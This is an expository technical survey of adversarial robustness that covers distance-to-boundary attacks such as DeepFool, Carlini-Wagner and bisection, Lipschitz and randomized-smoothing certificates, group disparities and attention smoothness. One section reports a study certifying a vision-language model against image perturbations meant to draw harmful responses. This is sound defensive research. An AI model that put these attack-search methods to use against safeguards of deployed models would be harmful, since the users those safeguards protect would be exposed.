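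For x² − 1, the steps from 3 lead to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.008. They approach the boundary at 1 without crossing it, so implementations make the change to the input slightly larger than the formula gives. With many input dimensions, the path can also bend, and it may not cross the boundary at the point closest to the starting input.

Repeating DeepFool's steps does not correct the distance estimate when the first step is far too long. For tanh(10x), whose boundary is at x = 0, the first step from 0.05 crosses the boundary and gives a distance of 0.059. The first step from 0.3 gives 10.1. By these estimates, the second input is about 170 times as far from the boundary as the first, but it is actually 6 times as far.

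### Two other searches

The attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner treats the search as a single optimization problem. With the notation above, the objective that *IWA* (2021) restates is:

minimize ‖δ‖ + λ · max( g(x + δ), −κ )

The first term is the length of the change. The second is a penalty that falls until class j leads by κ. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling at the boundary, so the solution measures the distance to class j. With a larger κ, it measures the distance to a point beyond the boundary, where the new label is more secure. Every pixel in the altered image must also stay within its permitted range.

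Users try a range of values for the weight λ because values that are too small or too large can give poor results. For tanh(10x) at x = 0.3, crossing the boundary gives a lower total than not moving for any λ above about 0.3. But a small step from the starting point reduces the penalty by only 0.099λ per unit of length, so a gradient-based search does not move unless λ exceeds about 10. If λ is very large, length has little effect on the total, and the search may return an unnecessarily long change.

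Bisection measures the distance to the boundary in one chosen direction, using only the predicted labels. It starts with the input and a differently labelled point in that direction, checks the label halfway between them, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Twenty rounds narrow an interval of length 1 to about a millionth. The distance found may be much longer than the shortest distance. If the boundary is flat and the input has 3,072 numbers, the distance in a typical random direction that reaches the boundary is about 80 times the shortest distance, measured in the 2-norm.

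The result can also depend on the path the search takes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which also uses only labels, and ran it ten times on the same image. The runs ended at two different altered images, at similar distances from the original.

Each of these methods finds a change that alters the label. The length of that change is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but none of the methods can rule out a shorter one. A weak search misses closer crossings and makes the input look safer than it is.

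### How much too long are the distances?

Exact methods do not scale to large networks, so Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, and others have designed attacks to search for the shortest change that crosses the decision boundary. Marro and Lombardi checked seven attacks on small networks by comparing them with an exact solver on about 2,250 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They used 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each and measured distance in the infinity-norm.

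The table shows how much the average distance found by a search exceeded the true average. R² measures how well a straight-line formula predicts the true distances from the ones found, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Search | Excess, MNIST | R², MNIST | Excess, CIFAR-10 | R², CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 44% | 0.761 | 32% | 0.847 |
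| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 11% | 0.975 | 19% | 0.952 |
| DeepFool | 22% | 0.923 | 6% | 0.989 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 0.910 | 11% | 0.926 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| Shortest from all seven searches | 4% | 0.992 | 2% | 0.997 |

A consistent error in measured distances does little harm when comparing inputs. On CIFAR-10, random noise gave distances 13 times too long, but they still tracked the true distances fairly well. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which moves along the boundary in search of a closer point, had a smaller average error there, but its distances were almost useless for comparing inputs. Its poor performance was partly due to its settings. With fewer, larger steps, its average overestimate on CIFAR-10 fell from 509% to 51%.

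Taking the shortest distance found by several attacks worked best, but the error still varied between networks. On MNIST, it ranged from 1.5% for one ordinary network to 8.8% for one trained adversarially, that is, on images altered to fool it. Such differences could distort a comparison between models. Marro and Lombardi also left out about 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases because the solver did not reach an exact answer, and attacks may be least accurate in those cases. Nobody has exact distances for networks of the size people normally use.

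### Distances around 100 photographs

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped more of the decision boundary than just the nearest point around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They studied two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training. All the networks classified all 100 images correctly.

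For each image, an optimizer searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If the boundary were a single flat surface, only the first search would succeed, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the surface. If the first direction were slightly inaccurate, later ones could also reach the surface, but usually much farther away. Many close crossings therefore suggest that the boundary bends or that several boundaries lie nearby.

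The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for ResNet-50 at different lengths of change make it possible to work out how many of the 100 images had a boundary within each distance, in the 2-norm:

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
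| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, almost every image had a boundary within 0.25, and 89 had one within that distance even in the tenth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from most images, but by very different amounts. Five images still had a boundary within 0.1, while for three others the search found none within 2, a difference of at least 20-fold. The search can miss closer crossings, so the counts of images with a boundary within a given distance are minimums. The range across all test images is probably wider, because the sample left out misclassified images, which Mickisch and colleagues found to be closer to the boundary on average.

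Paiton and colleagues then examined the space between these directions. For each image, they took the subspace spanned by the first few directions, drew 100 random directions within it, and used bisection to find the boundary along each. As they added dimensions, the distances grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. In most cases, the boundary was not much farther between the original directions than along them. They conclude that inputs with a different label fill large, continuous regions near ordinary images, contrary to an early hypothesis that such inputs lie in isolated pockets.

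The close crossings in many directions support that conclusion better than the slow growth does, because even with a single flat boundary, the distance in random directions would grow only with the square root of the number of dimensions. The measurements also leave out directions in which the boundary lies outside the permitted pixel range, which make up as many as 60% of directions for the network with ordinary training. The boundary is probably farthest away in these directions, so the true growth may be faster.

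### How the boundary curves

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a straight line has curvature 0. The decision boundary of a network with 3,072 inputs has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. A principal curvature is positive if the boundary bends towards the input in that direction and negative if it bends away.

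The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with a smooth activation. They measured the curvature of the ResNet-50 boundary around 50 images, in ten directions for each. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved at points reached by a small change to an image than at points between two ordinary test images, and more curved within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

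They also argue that earlier formulas for curvature are wrong because they give incorrect answers for spheres. The objection looks weak for one of these formulas, from Ben Poole and colleagues in 2016. Its average error on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1 was 0.1, which is exactly the error it would make if it returned the nine correct values of 1 plus a zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. That zero can be discarded.

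The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. With ordinary training, distances to the decision boundary were similar for ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16. With adversarial training, they were somewhat longer for the larger network, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The evidence covers only two architectures from the same family, and the curvature comparison for the larger one used just ten images.

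### What averages hide

The average distance to the decision boundary can fall for several reasons. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track this average over 1,000 images while training networks to classify clothing and digits. The average rose sharply after the first pass through the data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. Part of the decline came from images the network had just learned to classify correctly. The boundary had only recently moved past these images and was still close to them, which lowered the average for correctly classified images. But the distances of correctly classified images also declined more generally, and the newly learned images could not fully explain this.

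An average can also hide how many inputs fall short of a target. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to estimate distances to the decision boundary for several ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. One classifier was adversarially trained against changes of up to a set size in the infinity-norm, yet its average estimated distance was smaller than that size. DeepFool never underestimates the distance, so the true average was no larger.

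Suppose that all inputs in group A are 0.5 from the boundary, while half of group B are at 0.1 and half at 0.9. The average distance is the same in both groups, but which group is safer depends on the size of the change. A change of length 0.2 can move half of group B across the boundary but none of group A, whereas a change of length 0.6 can move all of group A across but still only half of group B.

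Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, therefore compare groups at every distance τ. For a group P, they plot the share of its members that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than τ from the boundary:

I_P(τ) = (correctly classified members of P farther than τ) / (all members of P)

They call it "robustness bias" when one group is significantly closer to or farther from the boundary than the rest. They summarize the curves by comparing the area under a group's curve with the area for the other groups. A score of −0.25 means that the group's area is 25% smaller.

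This summary has two weaknesses. First, the area under such a curve is the average distance with misclassified inputs counted as zero, so groups A and B would get the same score. Second, it mixes distance with accuracy. Even if every correctly classified input were equally far from the boundary, a group with 60% accuracy would score −0.25 against one with 80%. The second weakness matters here because the models were often wrong, with accuracies of about 66–71% on one set of face photographs and 46–51% on the other.

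Nanda and colleagues tested 151 groups. Some were the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories. The others came from the face datasets Adience and UTKFace, where the models predicted age. Both face datasets also have gender labels, and UTKFace has race labels. The models included five widely used convolutional networks and logistic regression, a linear model whose distances to the decision boundary can be computed exactly.

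On UTKFace, images of people labeled Black and of people aged 40 to 60 tended to lie closer to the boundary in all five networks. Images of people labeled Asian and of children up to 15 lay farther away. For people aged 15 to 25 and over 60, the result depended on the network. On Adience, distances were almost the same across genders. The study shows the gaps as curves and color charts without listing their sizes, so it gives better evidence of their direction than of their size. In one example, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.5 changed the predicted age group for an image of a Black woman but not for one of a white man.

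Some of the differences between UTKFace groups seemed to come from earlier training. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet already showed gaps after one pass through UTKFace. A network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage, but its predictions were still close to guesses.

The different ways of estimating distance often agreed on whether a group was closer to the boundary or farther away than the others:

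| Comparison | Same direction |
|---|---|
| Exact distance and DeepFool | 125 of 151 groups (83%) |
| Exact distance and Carlini-Wagner | 125 of 151 groups (83%) |
| Exact distance and certified radius | 101 of 151 groups (67%) |
| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, five networks | 708 of 755 cases (94%) |

The 83% agreement is surprisingly low because the exact distances came from a linear model, for which DeepFool's first step is exact if it uses the raw scores. Some of the disagreements may involve groups with almost no gap, where a tiny error reverses the direction of the gap. The certified radii came from randomized smoothing and so describe a smoothed version of the classifier, which helps explain their weaker agreement. On the five networks, the radii matched the attacks in about three-quarters of cases on CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, but in only 54% on CIFAR-100, barely better than chance. Nanda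 and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison.

### Do rankings of individual inputs agree?

Different attacks rank inputs in much the same order. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images by the size of the smallest change that altered the network's prediction, using three networks and six attacks. They compared the single-step FGSM attack with each of the others by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlations were mostly between 0.82 and 0.95, even though the sizes of the changes differed. For example, they identified the most robust images using a threshold of 0.39 for FGSM but 0.10 for the stronger PGD attack. A quick attack may therefore be adequate for ranking inputs even when it greatly overestimates their distances from the decision boundary.

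There is less evidence on whether changing the norm changes the order of inputs by distance. Raina and Gales don't state which norm they used to measure the changes from each attack, so their results can't answer this. The order can reverse in principle. The two inputs in the first section changed places when ranked by slope, and if their margins were equal, they would also change places when ranked by first-order distance. Mickisch and colleagues found that average distances in the two norms usually moved together during training, but this can happen even if many individual inputs change places.

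To some extent, the same inputs are close to the boundary in different models. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes some images that almost any attack can alter, some that resist attack on every model, and some that are vulnerable only on a particular model. Raina and Gales looked for images that were easy to attack on a fourth network but not on any of the other three. Their detection scores imply that such images made up less than 1% of each test set. If p is the share of such images, flagging every image would give an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy) of 2p/(1 + p), and the best score was only 0.018. In Paiton and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, distances varied less for one image across five training runs of the same model than they did between images within a single run.

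If an image is close to the decision boundaries of several models, the image itself may be ambiguous. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tests for this with artificial images from a generator that also supplies the true label. It measures an image's difficulty, independently of any classifier, by how much the generator's settings have to change before the true label changes. Photographs have no such generator, and a photograph's distance to a model's boundary cannot show whether the model is fragile there or the image really is close to another class.

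## What does a certified radius say about an input?

A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The older method divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks, but it certifies the majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input instead of its prediction on the input itself.

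### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

Let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) again be the gap between the predicted class's score and class j's, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. An input change of length t can lower the gap by at most Lt, so class j cannot overtake class c as long as

t < g(x) / L

The smallest of these limits over all other classes is a certified radius. The formula resembles the first-order distance estimate, but it uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at the input, so the result is a guarantee rather than an estimate. The formula works for any score whose sign matters, including the difference between the scores a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score responses) gives to two responses.

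Often we have only a constant L for the whole list of scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the radius is then the margin divided by √2·L. The factor of √2 is needed because the top score can fall while its rival rises. If moving the input a distance t changes the two scores by a and b, then a² + b² ≤ L²t², so the gap shrinks by at most |a| + |b| ≤ √2·Lt.

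For tanh(10x) at x = 1, dividing the margin by the global constant gives the radius of 0.1 from the first section, although the boundary is 1 away. Because every input's margin is divided by the same constant, ranking inputs by certified radius is the same as ranking them by margin, and the radii contain no information about how the slope varies.

### Choosing the ball

A local constant can give a larger radius, but it creates a circularity. The constant holds only inside the ball on which we computed it, so it cannot certify anything outside that ball. To certify a larger radius we need a larger ball, and the larger ball may have a larger constant. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, resolve this by trying every ball radius R and keeping the best result:

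certified radius = max over R of min( g(x) / L(g, B(x, R)), R )

For tanh(10x) at x = 1:

| Ball radius R | Local constant | Margin ÷ constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0018 | 551 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.828 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The size of the ball limits the radius in the first two rows, and the steepness limits it in the last two. The best choice is about 0.83, where the two limits are equal. The remaining gap of 0.17 exists because the proof assumes the whole path to the boundary is as steep as its steepest point.

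At x = 0.3 the best local radius is about 0.21, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.3. The global constant gave both inputs a radius of about 0.1, so only the local radius shows that one is much farther from the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that using local constants matters most for good classifiers. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes, so its global constant reflects only the transitions. Their bounds covered kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, where the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global bounds.

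Tsuzuku and colleagues used a small convolutional network to measure how much each step of the proof loosens the bound. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, so the first factor may be too high.

| Source of the loss | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bound used in place of the global constant | 39.9× | 1.42× |
| Global constant used in place of the local one | 1.13× | 1.02× |
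| Local certificate compared with the change DeepFool found | 1.82× | 1.15× |

Almost all of the loss came from the loose upper bound rather than from using a global constant. Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·cL to every wrong class's score, where c is the radius the user wants, so the network must learn margins that are large relative to its own Lipschitz constant. This raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. On a larger 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers, more than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, which is still tiny.

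### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input instead of computing a Lipschitz constant for the network. Each copy has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common class. The probability p_A that a noisy copy receives that class is a form of neighborhood agreement, the share of altered copies of an input that receive the most common prediction.

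Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius that researchers now use. With two classes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose someone moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too, and we need to know whether class A still gets more than half of it.
2. We know nothing about the original classifier except p_A, so we assume the worst one consistent with it. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because this puts the other class where the moved cloud gains the most.
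3. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For class A to cover a share p_A of the original cloud, the flat boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input.
4. Moving the input by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves class A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified radius, in the 2-norm, is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

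With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16 when the classifier assigns a fraction p_A = 0.99 of noisy copies of the input to the same class, 0.42 when p_A = 0.8 and 0.13 when p_A = 0.6. At a fixed σ, ranking inputs by certified radius is the same as ranking them by p_A.

The result is also a Lipschitz-margin certificate. Averaging over noise limits how steep the class probability can be, for any original classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most √(2/π), or about 0.8, when σ = 1, and this bound scales as 1/σ. Dividing p_A − 1/2 by the bound gives a certified radius, but it is only 0.31 for p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5. Transforming the probability by Φ⁻¹ gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, and dividing its value by that constant gives the full radius of 1.16.

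Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p_A alone. Extra information can help, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius that also uses the Lipschitz constant of the original classifier.

For tanh(10x), the method recovers the boundary distance exactly. The decision depends only on the sign of x, so a noisy copy of a positive input x is positive with probability Φ(x/σ), and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(x/σ)) = x. The steepness of the curve does not affect the radius. The radius also equals the boundary distance for any two-class linear classifier, because its boundary is flat, like that of the worst-case classifier used to derive the radius.

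### The ceiling set by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. The usual procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If all n copies receive the same class, the best lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), so even an input infinitely far from any boundary gets a finite radius:

| Noisy copies | Highest possible radius | With σ = 0.5 |
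|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 1.91 |

Raising the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A map of these radii therefore shows little difference among the smoothest inputs, since two inputs with true radii of 5σ and 20σ will nearly always both get 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists a radius of 2.0 for σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.9, so that entry is probably a misprint.

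Sampling also lowers radii that are below the ceiling, and does so unevenly. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, if 99% of the copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.99 instead of the 1.16 it would be without sampling error. If 60% agree, it is about 0.06 instead of 0.13. The first input loses more in absolute terms, but the second loses about half its radius.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the pattern of absolute losses to certify inputs faster. Its method estimates p_A roughly from a small sample, then looks up how many noisy copies of the input are needed to keep the loss of radius below a chosen limit. On ImageNet with σ = 1, this cut the total time from 962 to 250 minutes while limiting the loss to 0.05. Without this method, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. At that rate, a map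 of 10,000 photographs would take almost 13 days on one graphics processor.

The standard procedure has another effect on ambiguous inputs. It assumes that all copies outside the top class belong to a single rival, and it certifies nothing when p_A is below one half. The full formula uses the runner-up's probability p_B:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If 45% of an image's noisy copies get the top class and no other class gets more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 for σ = 0.5, but the standard procedure abstains. In a problem with many classes, a radius of zero may therefore mean only that the other votes are scattered.

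### Which classifier does the radius describe?

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network's prediction can change well inside the certified radius or stay the same far outside it.

Suppose a strip 0.01 wide, belonging to another class, lies 0.02 from an input. With σ = 0.5, only about 0.8% of the noisy copies land in the strip. If the rest are classified like the input, the certified radius is 1.2, although the original classifier's boundary is only 0.02 away. Conversely, suppose a class fills a ball of radius 20 around a small color photograph with 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves the image by about 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, so nearly every copy lands outside the ball. The smoothed classifier then assigns the photograph to a different class, even though the original boundary is 20 away.

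The choice of σ can also reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose input A has one flat boundary at a distance of 0.5, and input B has two parallel boundaries, one on each side at a distance of 0.6. The original classifier is more robust at B.

| σ | Certified radius at A | Certified radius at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | None |

With more noise, more of B's copies cross one of the two boundaries. A comparison between inputs therefore depends on how the classes are arranged over the whole width of the noise, not just on the nearest boundary.

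### Some classes lose more than others

Smoothing should favor some classes over others if their regions differ in shape. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that any class region that fits inside a ball shrinks once σ is large enough. In a two-class problem, a region that is a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. Narrow regions that extend to infinity in one direction, such as cones, also shrink, and neighboring classes gain the lost space.

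They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and smoothed them with the same amount of noise:

| σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | Average radius, errors counted as 0 | Average radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
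| 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Without smoothing or noise in training, class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%. At σ = 1, the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracies was 52 percentage points. In one example, accuracy was about 22% for cats and 68% for ships. The last column rises throughout, partly because a larger σ allows larger radii and partly because only the easiest images remain in the average.

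At σ = 1, training on ten noisy versions of each image raised the lowest accuracy of any class from 22% to 28%, but training on fifty lowered it to 3%.

These experiments give stronger evidence for the disparity than for its cause. Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the shape of the cat region in a trained network, and cats may also be harder to recognize under noise. When they smoothed a classifier trained without noise, using σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 0% on more than three-quarters of the classes but reached 98% on one. That collapse could have happened because noisy inputs were unlike the training data as easily as because the regions shrank.

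The same classes do badly on certified error. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) certified a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier against changes of up to 0.5 in the 2-norm and found high error for cats and dogs and low error for cars and ships. Adversarial training produced a similar pattern, so randomized smoothing is not its only source.

In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the disparity during training. They started from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for every other class. With zeros on the diagonal, each column adds up to one class's error rate. They proved a bound on the worst class's error that depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and added a penalty on that eigenvalue to the training objective. On CIFAR-10 and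 Tiny-ImageNet, the penalty significantly improved certified robustness for the worst class.

An average over all inputs can hide such losses, and methods that cause them can even score higher. A classifier that always answers "ship" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and gives the same answer on every noisy copy. At σ = 3, each correctly classified image gets the maximum radius of 11.4, so the average over all images is 1.14, more than double the best average in the table. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also found that existing training methods raised the average but consistently made hard inputs less robust. They reached a record average on CIFAR-10 with methods that included discarding hard inputs from training, but they recommend reporting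 the whole distribution of p_A instead of the average.

### Why the noise cannot follow the input

The proof above assumes that the input and its neighbors all get the same amount of noise. It therefore doesn't cover an obvious remedy, which is to use little noise near the boundary, where noise causes errors, and more noise far away, where the ceiling is too low.

Suppose class A covers the interval from −1 to 1 on a line. With σ = 0.25 at x = 0, almost every noisy copy stays inside the interval, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.96. If the rule for choosing σ assigns 2 to the point x = 0.1, only 38% of that point's copies stay inside and the prediction changes, so the true radius is at most 0.1. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) shows that earlier methods that varied the noise between inputs had no formal guarantee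 for their certified radii.

A valid proof has to account for the different noise at each neighbor, and in high dimensions this leaves almost no room for the noise level to vary. Gaussian noise in d dimensions nearly always has length close to σ√d. For d = 3,072 and σ = 0.5, the noisy copies lie in a thin shell about 27.7 from the input, and their distances typically vary by only about 0.35. Reducing σ by 5% moves the shell inward by 1.4, about four times that variation, so the two shells barely overlap. A classifier could give one answer on one shell and a different answer on the other, so knowing p_A at one noise level guarantees nothing about p_A at the other, even for the same input.

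Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much smaller σ can be at a neighboring point than at the input before certification becomes impossible. For p_A = 0.999, the neighbor's σ must be at least 90.8% of the input's on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. For an actual certificate, the two values must be even closer, because these limits ignore the distance between the points. They also built a valid method with a slowly varying σ, which eased some of the problems of constant noise, but they think further improvement is necessary.

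### Vision-language models

Certifying one input with 100,000 noisy copies is impractical when a language model has to write an answer for each copy. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how far the number of copies can be reduced. They gave LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, a set of harmful requests, each with an image. They kept the text of each request fixed, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and had a second model, Gemma 2, judge each response as harmful or harmless. If most responses are harmless, an attacker must change the image by more than the certified radius to alter the majority verdict.

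With 100 copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 copies and about 50% of its value with 10,000. The paper's formula puts the radius with n copies at roughly 1 − 5.4/√n of its value with unlimited sampling, at 99.9% confidence, which predicts 56% and 49% for these two comparisons. On four graphics processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. The time saved justifies the smaller radius for some purposes, but a map made from 100 copies also cannot show a radius above 0.75. For one of the four requests plotted individually, the model gave mostly harmful responses, so there was no harmless majority to certify.

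The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius stays valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but they assume that it mislabels harmless and harmful responses at the same rate. Suppose 60% of the responses are harmless, and the judge labels all of them correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones as harmless. It then labels 76% of all responses as harmless, and the radius is 0.35 instead of 0.13, before any allowance for sampling. The certificate covers only changes to the image, because Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words.

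## How can smoothness be measured when the input is text?

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Unlike a pixel, a token cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A network therefore has no derivative with respect to its text, and we have to decide what "nearby" means before we can measure smoothness. Researchers have used four definitions of "nearby".

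| Two texts are close if they have similar… | What we can measure | What a small distance does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input | Jacobian norm or local Lipschitz constant | That any other text lies within that distance |
| Activations, the vectors inside the model | How far the output moves when an activation moves | That the texts mean the same thing |
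| Tokens, with only a few edits between them | The number of edits that leave the decision unchanged | That the edits preserve the meaning |
| Meanings | Neighborhood agreement across paraphrases | That the model receives similar numbers |

### Embeddings and attention

A model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. From there, the model is a function of continuous inputs, so the methods used for images apply. But almost no points in the embedding space correspond to actual text. If the nearest alternative to a token is at distance 1, a certified radius of 0.5 does not cover any replacement a user could type for that token.

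The main mathematical obstacle is self-attention, the operation through which each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens. For token vectors x₁ to xₙ, the output at position i is a weighted average, multiplied by a learned matrix V:

outputᵢ = V · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(xᵢᵀAᵀxⱼ)

A is another learned matrix, and the weights Pᵢⱼ in each row add up to 1. This function has no global Lipschitz constant, as a small example shows. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, A and V are 1, and three tokens have the values 0, R and −R. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is 0. Raising its value slightly to ε shifts its weight towards R and away from −R, and its output becomes about ε(1 + 2R²)/3. The slope is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases.

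This matters less in practice than it might seem. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs form a finite set, which is necessarily bounded. Most transformers also have normalization layers that rescale each token's vector before attention, so the vectors cannot exceed a length R that depends only on the layer's parameters. For n tokens with vectors no longer than R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that

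Lipschitz constant ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n )

For the three tokens above with R = 10, the bound is about 625, while the true slope is 67. The bound must hold for every sequence of three tokens within that radius, so it is the same for all of them.

It also grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and in the worst case the true constant does too. If every token attends only to the same token, moving that token by t can move all n outputs by t, for a combined change of t√n. But if all the tokens are identical and V leaves vectors unchanged, the Jacobian norm is 1 for any number of tokens.

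Real text falls between these extremes. Castin and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The norm grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the norm. The exception was the pretrained GPT-2, where the norm could grow faster than √n, apparently because the size of the token vectors varied with passage length. Differences in measured smoothness between prompts of different lengths could therefore partly reflect length. However, these norms combine changes in all n outputs, whereas next-token prediction uses only the output at the last position.

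### How the attention is distributed

The bound above ignores where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that takes this into account for a particular input:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ sᵢ )

Here X is the matrix of token vectors, P is the matrix of attention weights, and sᵢ is how sharply token i's weights respond to a change in the scores that determine them. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row, then s is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂):

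| Attention weights | Limit on s |
|---|---|
| Everything on one token | 0 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 on another | 0.18 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 |
| Spread evenly over 100 tokens | 0.01 |

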